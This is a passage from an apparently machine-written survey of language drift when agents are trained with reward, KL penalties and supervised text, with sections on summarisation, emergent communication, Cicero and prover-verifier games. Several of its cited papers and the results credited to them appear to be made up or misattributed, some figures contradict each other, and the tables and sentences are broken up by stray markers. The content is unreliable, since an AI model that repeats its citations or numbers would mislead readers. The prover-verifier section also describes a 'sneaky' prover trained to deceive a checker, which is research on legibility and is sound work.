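| 0.05 | 2,400 to 1 |

The preference flips from English to the code when β falls below 1/log(200,000), or about 0.082. The optimum is far more sensitive to β than to λ. Once λ is small, halving it roughly halves the share of English, whereas halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the odds in favour of the code by about 22,000. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for one summarising task and 0.03 for another, but their learned rewards were on a different scale, so these values are not directly comparable with those in the table.

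*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimum, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a few outputs. The proof rules out a probability of exactly zero, but 0.0004 would satisfy it. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) is more informative. If the best option has reference probability q and leads all others by at least Δ in reward, its share at the optimum is at least

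q / (q + (1 − q) × exp(−Δ/β))

For a code word with q = 0.000001 and a lead of 1 over every other message, this is 99.8% at β = 0.05.

The penalty also lowers task success slightly. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into a part for the model's success rate and parts for the distributions of its successes and failures. Keeping the reference model's wording within successes and within failures doesn't lower reward, so the optimum keeps it. The part for the success rate does lower reward. If the reference model succeeds half the time and β is 0.2, the optimal model succeeds 99.3% of the time, or 91% if the divergence is reversed, as in supervised training. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves a related trade-off for models rewarded only for correct final answers.

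### One changed word or twenty

The argument for the 1/λ bound also applies to the KL penalty. A speaker initialized as a copy of the reference model starts with zero divergence, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the divergence can reach at most 1/β. At β = 0.05 this limit is 20 nats, or an average of one nat per word in a 20-word message.

The penalty adds up word by word. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, for a closely related penalty, that if a model departs from its reference at a constant fraction of positions, the penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Long strings of nonsense therefore incur a large penalty, but a single odd word may incur only a small one. Suppose the reference gives "child" a probability of 0.5 and "punk" 0.001 at one position. With β = 0.1, "punk" becomes as likely as "child" if it earns 0.1 × log 500, or about 0.62, more reward. A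 message with 20 such substitutions would have to earn 12.4 more, which is impossible when the highest reward is 1.

So the penalty should prevent garbled messages more reliably than isolated changes of meaning. In the scene game, the speaker with the KL penalty wrote fairly fluent messages that were sometimes false. Some of those errors may have come from the original captioner, whose descriptions were also sometimes wrong.

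### Likelihood inside the reward

Lee and colleagues' reward for likely English looks almost the same as a KL penalty. The exact difference appears in an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* states as a lemma:

−KL(speaker ‖ reference) = entropy of speaker + average log reference probability

The likelihood reward has only the second term. Without the entropy term, the score does not reward variety, so the speaker does best by always sending the most likely message that earns the task reward.

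Suppose three sentences would work equally well in the task, and the language model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A speaker that uses them in those proportions gets an average log probability of −1.03, while a speaker that always uses the first gets −0.69. The repetitive speaker therefore gets a higher likelihood reward, but it also gets a KL penalty of 0.69, while the varied speaker's penalty is zero.

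| Device | Term added to the score | Messages averaged over | Best choice among equally rewarded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on human text | λ × average log speaker probability | People's | Human frequencies |
| KL penalty | −β × average log(speaker probability / reference probability) | The speaker's own | The reference model's frequencies |
| Likelihood in the reward | β × average log language-model probability | The speaker's own | Only the likeliest message |

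On the photo captions, Lee and colleagues' speaker used 2,867 different words before the game, 3,197 after training on the German alone and 2,438 after training with the likelihood reward. The researchers also found that the last speaker overused common words. This is what one would expect from the missing entropy, but their objective wasn't a pure case, because it had a separate bonus for unpredictable word choices. If α is the weight of such a bonus, the optimum is proportional to

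(language-model probability)^(β/α) × exp(task reward / α)

When α equals β, this is the KL-penalised optimum with the language model as the reference. When β is twice α, the three sentences have probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The speaker still varies its messages but favours common ones.

Their language model also never received the French caption, and an entropy bonus cannot fix that. Lazaridou and colleagues' reference model did receive the picture the speaker had to describe, so it could assign a low probability to a fluent caption of something else.

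Jaques and colleagues compared the likelihood reward with two methods based on the KL penalty. They expected the likelihood reward to produce a model that always picks the same note in a given context, so after training they sampled notes at random according to the model's scores. Listeners rated the resulting melodies about as highly as those of one KL method, and higher than those of the other. The missing entropy term matters less if something else, such as this sampling, supplies the variety.

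### The direction of the divergence

The direction of a KL divergence determines which departures it penalizes heavily. Cross-entropy on human text contains KL(human ‖ speaker), usually called the *forward* divergence, which is large if the speaker gives a very low probability to something that people write. The KL penalty normally uses KL(speaker ‖ reference), the *reverse* divergence, which is large if the speaker writes things to which the reference model gives a very low probability.

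Suppose a speaker's messages initially follow the human reference distribution, and the speaker then replaces half of them with a string that has probability 0.000001 under that reference. Human messages are now half as likely, so the forward divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The reverse divergence is about 6.2 nats. If the string's reference probability were zero, the reverse divergence would be infinite, but the forward divergence would still be about 0.69 nats.

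Now suppose that the speaker writes only English but stops using messages that make up half of what people write. The reverse divergence is 0.69 and the forward divergence is infinite. So supervised training on human text is better at keeping all of English available, and the KL penalty is better at discouraging messages that are not English. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found the reverse penalty more effective for training a small language model on mathematics, probably because the forward penalty kept the model's outputs more varied than the task needed.

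The divergence a paper describes for its penalty may not be the one used in training. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that several ways of coding the penalty do not produce the intended gradient. Citing that work, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that GRPO, a policy-gradient method for large language models, may have used the forward divergence instead of the intended reverse divergence.

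## Experiments that mix supervised and reward training

The combined score has a known optimum, but only experiments can show how close a real network gets to it and how the network's language changes during training. The most useful experiments train the same network with different amounts of supervision, then measure both its task score and its language. One of the clearest examples is in news summarisation, where a single network writes for human readers and no second agent adapts to it.

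### Summaries with high scores and broken sentences

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a recurrent network on 287,113 news articles with human summaries. They then continued training it on either a ROUGE-L reward alone or that reward combined with the original likelihood loss. ROUGE-L measures how many words a summary shares with the human one in the same order. Unlike a pure task reward, it depends on wording, so one might expect it to keep the summaries readable.

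To check, the researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10. Five people rated each summary without knowing which system, or person, had written it. (ROUGE-1 in the table counts shared words in any order.)

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
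| Reward and likelihood | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only network had the best ROUGE scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. One about the racing driver Jenson Button ended with "In" and "And" as separate sentences, yet its ROUGE-1 score was 50, compared with 44 for the mixed network's summary of the same article. ROUGE counts matching words even when the sentence around them is broken. Paulus and colleagues had blocked all their networks from using the same three-word sequence twice in a summary, which removed most repetition. Without that rule, the readability gap might have been wider.

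Adding the likelihood loss made the sentences readable again but lowered the reward. The mixed network kept about 40% of the reward-only network's gain in ROUGE-L. On a second collection, from the New York Times, it kept about 94%, but the readability ratings cover only the first collection. In those ratings, the mixed network scored slightly higher than the likelihood-only network, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. Readable summaries could also be wrong. For example, the mixed network wrote the grammatical but false statement that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

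The likelihood loss had a weight of 0.0016, against 0.9984 for the reward loss, but the two losses are on different scales. The reward loss multiplies each word's log probability by the difference in ROUGE between a sampled summary and the network's default one. If that difference is 0.05, each word counts about 31 times as much as in the likelihood loss, rather than the 624 times implied by the weights alone. The reward updates also vary in direction from sample to sample and partly cancel, while the likelihood updates consistently push towards human wording.

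### Learning English before or after self-play

*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared teaching agents a human language before self-play with letting them invent a code through self-play and then learn to translate it into a human language. Some researchers had hoped the second approach would work. Ryan Lowe had told The Register in 2017 that natural language does not emerge naturally.

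The experiments used two games. In one, the speaker describes an object with six properties in an artificial language that has a word for each value. In the other, the speaker describes a photograph in English, and the listener has to pick that photograph out of ten. The language score measured how well the listener did when paired with an expert speaker of the target language. It therefore shows whether the agents understand the language, and only indirectly whether they would write it well.

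Agents did best when they received all their human examples before any self-play. One reason is that inventing a code is hard. If the speaker's messages carry no information, the listener earns no more reward by using them, so it doesn't learn to, and the speaker then earns no more reward by improving them. Invented codes also differ too much from the target language to help agents learn it.

A third reason is that late supervision can break a working code. Suppose self-play produces a code in which "hat" stands for books, "ball" for hats and "book" for balls. A few human examples then teach the agents that "hat" means hats. Both "hat" and "ball" now mean hats, and the agents have no word for books. If they learn the human meaning of "hat" before self-play, the reward encourages them to use the other two words for the other two items.

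Lowe and colleagues saw this happen in a game with ten words and ten meanings, where the human examples covered four of the words. Agents that started with self-play ended up using different words for the same meaning and could no longer do the task. Agents that learned the four words first then found distinct meanings for other words during self-play. Those meanings may not have been the right ones, because fixing four words still leaves 6! = 720 of the original 3,628,800 codes that solve the game perfectly.

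Even training on invented languages with an ideal structure didn't help much. The researchers wrote 50 artificial languages that differed from the target language only in which words had which meanings and in the order of the properties. An agent trained on these languages needed three times as many examples of the target language to reach 95% accuracy as one trained on agents that had seen such examples from the start.

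Supervised training has to continue after self-play begins, however. In the photograph game, agents that went from supervised training to uninterrupted self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Most rounds of self-play lowered the listener's score with the English speaker, and the next round of supervised updates raised it by more than it had fallen. Freezing the speaker for some rounds helped slightly. The remaining differences between schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold in other settings.

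### Seeded iterated learning

In these schedules, the agents return to the same human examples again and again. Lu and colleagues developed a method that uses human examples only at the start. After ordinary supervised training, *seeded iterated learning* repeats the following steps, in which the "student" is the pair of agents that the researchers will eventually keep:

1. Copy the student speaker and listener. The copies are the "teacher".
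2. Train the teacher on the task reward alone, for 4,000 steps in the translation game.
3. Have the teacher speaker write a message for each practice sentence, always choosing its most likely next word.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages, for only 200 steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on the task, for 300 steps.
6. Start again with a copy of the improved student.

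The student speaker never trains on the reward directly. It learns from the teacher's messages, some of which have drifted, but in 200 training steps it should pick up regular patterns more easily than the teacher's oddities. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned the student's English a higher probability than the teacher's. The teacher's training also has to be the right length. In a small signalling game, training the teacher too briefly limited the task score, while training it too long meant the student learned from a teacher that had already drifted.

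In the French-to-German game, Lu and colleagues compared their method with a supervised likelihood term at three weights. The fluency column gives the messages' negative log-likelihood in nats under a language model trained on captions, so lower is better. The last column shows how often an image-matching model found the right photograph among 20 from the English message.

| Training | Final German (BLEU) | English messages (BLEU) | Fluency cost | Photograph found |
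|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Reward and supervised term, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Reward and supervised term, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Reward and supervised term, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

(The table takes the scores from the point in training with the best German. By then, the reward-only speaker had lost 14.9 points of English, more than the 10.2 that Lu and colleagues give in their text.)

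With a weight of 1, the supervised term kept the speaker's English intact without lowering the German score. A weight of 0.1 was too small to prevent drift, and a weight of 5 lowered the German score by about 2.5 points. The objective alone does not guarantee as much protection as the supervised term gave, because the human text came from TED talks while the game used photo captions. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and the most fluent messages, but it did not improve how well the messages matched the photographs.

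Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which left both the German and the English worse than training on the reward alone did. They blame the penalty's entropy term, because removing it improved the results. Their reference model probably also hurt the results, because it never saw the French sentence, like Lee and colleagues' language model. Using a frozen copy of the original speaker as the reference would have been a fairer test.

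### The late collapse and a combined method

Both methods looked worse in the team's next paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020). The team trained agents in the same game for 200,000 steps. With the supervised likelihood term, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly collapsed, a result the researchers could reproduce. A larger weight on this term delayed the collapse but lowered the German score.

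Lu and colleagues suspected that the English score collapsed because the TED talks differed from the captions. They compared the directions in which the task loss and the supervised loss pushed the speaker's weights. Early on, the two directions were unrelated on average. When the English score collapsed, they began to oppose each other, so a step that improved the German tended to worsen the speaker's fit to the talks. This is a correlation, and the researchers say the exact mechanism is unclear, but it fits the theoretical concern that human text from other situations gives incomplete protection against drift.

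Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, and the student's own messages were likely English. But the student gave a much lower probability to the translations that people had written for the same captions, which is the kind of loss that the forward KL divergence measures. This may be partly because the student imitates only the teacher's most likely wording, and partly because the method never returns to human text.

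The combined method changes only step 2 of the procedure, where the teacher now trains on the task reward and the supervised likelihood term together. The student still imitates the teacher, so it never has to follow two conflicting losses in the same update. In the plotted results, the German score was similar to that of the two older methods, the English score ended highest, and there was no collapse. The fit to human translations was better than with seeded iterated learning but worse than with the supervised term alone. A variant that instead added human text to the messages the student imitates in step 4 was unstable and needed heavy tuning to do as well.

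Training for 200,000 steps took 24 hours with the combined method, 18 with seeded iterated learning and 17 with reward alone, so the extra time needed for the added protection was manageable at this scale.

### Pretraining text in GPT-3

OpenAI used a supervised likelihood term at a much larger scale when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The reward came from a model trained to predict which answers people preferred, so it depended partly on wording, and the experiment doesn't show what a pure task reward would do. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 also kept each model close to a copy trained on human demonstrations.

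The reward-trained models scored worse on several public tests. To counter this, the researchers also trained them on GPT-3's original training text, using eight pretraining examples for each answer generated during reward training. The table shows results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few solved examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reward and KL penalty | Reward, KL penalty and pretraining text |
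|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining text restored most of what the model had lost, but not on every benchmark. On DROP without solved examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model with only the KL penalty scored 13.1, and the model with pretraining text scored 15.2.

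Strengthening the KL penalty did not work as well as mixing in pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight to 2, a hundred times the usual value, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover, even though the reference model was the original GPT-3, which did well on these tests. The reward also fell sharply. The scores probably didn't recover because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to the practice prompts. A model can stay close to its reference on those prompts and still change on other inputs, which the pretraining text covers.

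The pretraining text couldn't replace the KL penalty either. Even with the text included, human ratings were poor when the penalty's weight was zero and best when it was about 0.01 or 0.02. In this experiment, the supervised term seems mainly to have protected abilities that the practice prompts didn't exercise, while the penalty kept the answers from getting worse as training raised the learned reward.

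None of these measurements directly tests language drift. Adding the pretraining text made little difference to which answers people preferred, so there is no sign that it improved the wording. The closest measure is the model's fit to pretraining text, which often worsened throughout training when the researchers used four pretraining examples per practice answer instead of eight. The supervised term in the objective therefore preserved the fit only when its gradient was estimated well enough.

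### Mixing in recent reasoning models

Training on human- or model-written demonstrations before reinforcement learning is now standard for large language models. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) explains that training on code and agent tasks can hardly proceed without this stage, because the model rarely produces well-formed code or valid tool calls and so gets almost no reward. Lowe and colleagues gave much the same reason for starting small agents with supervised training.

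Researchers disagree about whether to keep training on demonstrations after that. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, report that blending supervised and reward training beat either one alone. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, for finishing the supervised stage first. Huang and colleagues compared success on maths problems, so their result is not evidence that the blended model's solutions are easier to read.

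*RLSR* (2025) compares reinforcement learning alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and concludes that the combination "better preserves linguistic fluency". Its evidence is that the combination scored higher on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges which of two answers is better. Content, helpfulness and length also affect the judge's choice, so the scores can't isolate fluency. Reinforcement learning alone did better on 9 to 12 of 18 classification benchmarks, depending on the model and the training data.

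### Fluency scores, small networks and tuned weights

In the translation game, language models also supplied the fluency scores, which Lu and colleagues compared with human judgement. They asked 22 people to choose the better of two English sentences and collected about 950 choices. When participants could see the French original, they preferred speakers trained with either the supervised term or seeded iterated learning to the original speaker from before the game, each about 60% of the time. These leads could be due to chance. When participants saw only the English, they preferred the original speaker to the one trained with seeded iterated learning 59% of the time, although the language model had rated the original as less fluent. This lead could also be due to chance. The reward-only speaker clearly lost to every alternative, so the automatic score was reliable for detecting severe drift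 but not for ranking the remedies.

Keeping a speaker close to its starting point also preserves the mistakes it started with, and these speakers made many on rare words. For example, when asked to translate a caption about a man climbing a rock wall, the original speaker wrote "a man named after a rock man". After training with the supervised term, it wrote "a man's being a kind of a kind of a kind", and after seeded iterated learning, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad".

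The networks were also tiny, with a single recurrent layer of 256 units. Talks and captions had to share these few weights, which may explain both why the talks protected the captions as well as they did and why the two losses eventually conflicted. Neither effect necessarily carries over to a large language model. Lowe and colleagues left pretraining on large text collections to later work.

The weights that worked in one experiment don't carry over to another. Paulus and colleagues used 0.0016, Lu and colleagues got their best balance with 1, and Ouyang and colleagues settled on 27.8, and each experiment's losses were on a different scale. Even within a single model, Ouyang and colleagues found that some tests were more sensitive to the weight than others. Both Lu's and Ouyang's teams chose their weights by training with several values and comparing the results, which requires a measure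 of the language that the researchers trust.

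## Whether a supervised loss is the only way to keep English

Several research groups have trained agents on a task reward with no supervised updates during that stage, and some of these agents kept writing readable English. The task reward contained no information about English, so that information must have come from another part of the training set-up.

### Reward for the plan, human text for the wording

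A bargaining agent has to decide what to propose and how to phrase it. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applied the reward only to the choice of proposal. It used the 2017 game of books, hats and balls, and a newly collected set of 6,682 conversations in which people haggled over items advertised on Craigslist.

In their system, hand-written rules reduce each message to a coarse move, such as propose(price=150). A network chooses the next move from fewer than ten types. The agent then looks up a sentence that a person used for the same type of move in a similar context and fills in its own price. Reward training can change which moves the agent makes but not the stored sentences.

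For comparison, He and colleagues trained other agents to choose their words one at a time. Both kinds of agent practised with a frozen partner that had learned from human dialogues. People then chatted with the agents and rated how humanlike their behaviour was, from 1 to 5. Human players scored 4.3 in the Craigslist task and 4.6 in the item game.

| Training | Craigslist, words | Craigslist, moves | Item game, words | Item game, moves |
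|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Reward for own profit | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Reward for an equal outcome | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Reward for a long conversation | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The agents that chose moves scored higher under every reward. On Craigslist, the word-level agents mostly repeated themselves. Three sentences made up 81.6% of what the profit-seeking agent wrote, and all of what each of the other two wrote. One of the profit-seeking agent's most common sentences was "i can pick it up", so under that reward it still used English rather than a private code, but very little of it.

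Reward training usually made the move-level agents less human-like too. Their sentences came from people, so the cause was probably their strategy. The profit-seeking agent refused to compromise because its simulated partner tended to give in after a few turns. Human partners didn't tend to give in, and on Craigslist the agent reached agreement with them in only 22% of conversations.

Hand-written moves work only in simple domains. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi had a network learn its own moves from human dialogues (*Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, 2019). An encoder reads the conversation and sets ten variables, each with 20 possible values, and a decoder turns these values into a sentence. Both parts first learn to imitate people. The reward then updates only the encoder, so the decoder keeps what it learned about English.

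Zhao and colleagues tested this on the item game and on MultiWoz, a collection of 10,438 conversations about tasks such as finding a train. In MultiWoz, the agent replies to recorded human conversations and a script checks whether its replies contain the requested information, so there is no listener that could learn a new code.

| Task | Reward applied to | Perplexity, before and after | Task result, before and after |
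|---|---|---|---|
| Item game | Words | 5.23 → 8.23 | 3.75 → 7.61 points |
| Item game | Learned moves | 5.35 → 6.14 | 2.65 → 7.27 points |
| MultiWoz | Words | 3.98 → 17.11 | 61.0% → 79.1% success |
| MultiWoz | Learned moves | 4.05 → 5.22 | 57.4% → 79.2% success |

On MultiWoz, the word-level agent learned to satisfy the script with strings of train numbers, days and places, and its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The agent with learned moves had the same success rate, and its BLEU score fell from 19.1 to 12.8. Some of that drop may reflect fuller answers rather than worse English. Adding one supervised update per hundred reward updates made the word-level agent's output readable again but limited its success.

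In the item game, the word-level agent did get one supervised update for every four reward updates, the ratio Lewis and colleagues used in 2017. Its perplexity still rose by 57%, compared with 7% in their experiment, and it ended with only five different replies. It had learned to keep demanding the hat and the ball until the simulated partner yielded. Zhao and colleagues used a different network, so a ratio that preserves language in one network may not work in another. Their agent with learned moves went from 58 different replies to 202.

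A frozen decoder is reliable only for inputs like those in its training data. Zhao and colleagues also tried representing moves as continuous numbers, but reward training was then often unstable. They suspect that the encoder began producing values that the human dialogues had never covered, for which the decoder could output anything.

Meta's 2022 system Cicero separates planning from wording in a much harder game. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets simultaneously. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe a planner that chooses an *intent*, meaning a set of moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model then writes a message to match. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's support, the message might be "Could you support me into BUL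 in return?" The language model had learned from internet text and from human Diplomacy games containing 12.9 million messages.

To train this model, the researchers needed an intent for every human message, so they had another model predict what the two players would do if the conversation stopped there. The language model learned from human games which words go with which plans, so the method preserves the meaning of messages as well as their grammar. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version that knew the state of the game but not the intent. Perplexity hardly differed (7.70 and 7.94), so it would have been a poor measure of this improvement.

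Cicero also filters out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give away too much. It scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an anonymous online league. The comparison of message quality doesn't include a model trained to write messages that help it win, so it cannot show how much drift the separation prevented.

Cicero's planner can still choose intents that human text covers poorly. People rarely announce an attack honestly, so a hostile plan sometimes gave the language model an unfamiliar input. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) finds that Cicero's conversations are also more transactional than those of the best human players, with less of the alliance building those players rely on.

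### What a fixed listener accepts

Human wording can lose its human meaning if the listener keeps learning. In the strategy game MiniRTS, for example, the meaning of "swordman" shifted toward "spearman". The teams of He and Zhao avoided this by freezing the simulated partner.

A frozen listener breaks the relabelling symmetry, but it still acts on every string it receives, English or not. If it responds to each of the 10^21 seven-word strings in the earlier example with one of ten acts, then an average of 10^20 strings lead to each act, and perhaps a million of those are English. For every English wording, there are about 10^14 non-English strings that earn the same reward.

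A speaker that starts from English will never try most of these strings, but it can easily find ones close to English, such as sentences with missing or repeated words. It can also find strings that exploit the listener's habits. The "hat" and "ball" loophole is one example, and Lazaridou and colleagues' best speaker likewise did better with its fixed listener than with people.

If the listener is a person, a message succeeds only when that person understands it, though it might still be as ungrammatical as "hats hats me". The practical difficulty is that people would have to take part in a large number of conversations, since He and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000.

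A compromise is to train with a model listener and then test with people, as Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) did in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*. In their game, the speaker describes one of four images and the listener picks it out. Each image comes up five times in 20 rounds. People who play such games often shorten their descriptions as they go, from something like "the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" to "the patio". In earlier tests, even capable models kept writing long descriptions.

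The speaker was Gemma-3-12B, an openly available model. It wrote four descriptions of each target, and training raised the probability of the shortest successful description relative to longer or failed ones. The comparison used only success and word count.

The trained speaker's messages to people became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while success rose by about 15%. In a game with tangrams, which are abstract shapes, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Speakers trained for success alone were more accurate with people, but their messages grew 7% longer over the game. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only brevity in the photograph game, a model listener's accuracy fell almost to chance.

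The speaker shortened its messages much as people do. It stopped mentioning kites when two of the photographs showed kites, and it dropped small grammatical words before nouns and verbs. A fluency score based on ordinary text would probably count the missing words as structural drift. Yet people responded to these messages faster than to the longer ones from the speaker trained on success alone. Keeping messages easy to understand is therefore a different aim from keeping them close to ordinary written English.

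In the signalling game, a penalty on length favoured arbitrary one-word codes. The Gemma speaker shortened its English instead, for several possible reasons. It had learned from human text before the game, its prompt contained human captions, and its listener had also trained on captions. The training method also included a KL term that kept the speaker near its starting point. Vaduguru and colleagues say their approach needs no additional human-produced data. They did not need human data from repeated conversations, but their set-up still drew on human usage in all these ways. They didn't remove these influences one at a time, so we can't tell which of them kept the messages in English.

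### A listener that checks for deception

A speaker can exploit a frozen listener, and a listener that learns can drift along with the speaker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the listener learn but also trained the speaker to deceive it. Their speaker, the *prover*, writes solutions to school maths problems. The listener, or *verifier*, is a smaller model that estimates whether a solution is correct. Both come from the GPT-4 family and had been trained on human-written maths.

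Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect ones that do.

A solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't, so a helpful prover cannot gain by being convincing but wrong.

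The sneaky role makes it hard for the two models to develop a private signal that marks solutions as correct. Suppose the helpful prover started adding "zib" to its correct solutions and the verifier learned to score solutions with "zib" higher. The sneaky prover would add "zib" to wrong solutions, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to check solutions under time pressure. Training a prover only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to check. With the new method, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on, and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The helpful prover solved more problems than the starting model but fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

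They also prove a theorem about an idealised version in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and the prover may be any deterministic function. An equilibrium exists exactly when two conditions can hold together: the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and accepted, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Neither condition requires English. Both would still hold if the prover encrypted all its working except the final answer and the verifier decrypted it, or if the verifier ignored the working and solved each problem itself.

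The theorem therefore cannot explain why the solutions became easier for people to check, and Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that they did. A plausible explanation is that the verifier was too weak to solve the problems alone and, because it had been trained on human text, was best at following ordinary written maths.

### One listener, several tasks

Jacob and colleagues protect the listener's English by giving it several speakers with different tasks. Their theorem extends the game with two meanings and two messages to two speakers who share a listener, one speaker for task A and one for task B. Each speaker sees a triangle or a square and says "push red" or "push blue", and the listener pushes a button. In task A, red is right for the triangle and blue for the square. In task B, the reverse is right.

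Let y be the probability that the listener pushes the button named in the message. Let x_A and x_B be the probabilities that each speaker says "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. Perfect English means x_A = 1 in task A and x_B = 0 in task B. Following the gradient of the combined reward gives

rate of change of x_A = (y − ½)/2

rate of change of x_B = −(y − ½)/2

rate of change of y = (x_A − x_B)/2

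The theorem assumes that both speakers start with the same x, so y doesn't move at first. If y is above one half, x_A rises and x_B falls, and the growing difference between them raises y. The listener ends with perfect English whatever the speakers' starting x. In the game with one task, a listener that starts out following English 70% of the time stops following it when paired with a speaker that starts at 20%, but with two tasks and both speakers starting at x = 0.2, the same listener keeps English.

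This works because the speakers' errors cancel. A speaker with x = 0.2 follows English only 20% of the time in task A, but the same habit follows English 80% of the time in task B. If the speakers start with different habits, the equations preserve English only when

(y − ½) + (x_A − x_B)/√2 > 0

For example, let y = 0.7, x_A = 0.2 and x_B = 0.6, so that the speakers follow English 20% and 40% of the time. The sum is about −0.08, and the listener loses its English.

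The theorem has other restrictive assumptions. Each agent has a single adjustable number, which builds in the assumption that the two messages call for different acts. The two tasks are exact opposites with equal weight, and learning follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Having several tasks helps a listener that already leans toward English to stay there, but it doesn't identify which code is English, because the fully swapped code still earns the full reward in both tasks.

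In MiniRTS, Jacob and colleagues created new tasks by changing how strong each type of unit was against the others. Each version of the game had its own instructor, and all the instructors shared one executor. The last column below is for that executor paired with the original instructor, which had learned only from people.

| Executor trained on | Games in total | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with the original instructor |
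|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 45,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions | 135,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Jacob and colleagues mainly compare executors that played the same number of games per version. In that comparison, the executor trained on three versions leads by 12 points with the original instructor, but it had played three times as many games in total. With equal totals, it leads by only 1.5 points. On three further versions of the game, with instructors it had not trained with, it leads by 2 to 4 points at equal totals.

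Win rates also depend on how well the executor fights, so a more direct measure of semantic drift is how often it built a different unit from the one ordered. The probability of this, summed over unit types, was 2.98 after training on one version and 1.98 after training on three. Multitask training therefore reduced semantic drift by about a third, whereas in the theorem it prevents drift entirely.

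### Diplomacy without messages

Players can also have conventions about moves. In no-press Diplomacy they cannot talk, so they depend on shared expectations about how others will act. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned by self-play without human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where it had no allies to coordinate with.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) reports that in the seven-player game, DORA settled into a style of play radically different from that of agents trained on human games. A single DORA agent did no better than average among human-trained agents, while a single human-trained agent lost heavily among DORA agents. Each style worked among agents that shared it, as a private code does. With only a reward for winning in self-play, DORA had no way to learn which style people use.

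*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) used a penalty to supply that information. Its agent searches for good moves, with a penalty of weight λ for departing from a fixed policy that imitates human players. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored about 5% higher than search without the penalty and was about 6% better at predicting human moves. With λ = 0.1, it was significantly stronger than the imitation policy and predicted human moves equally well.

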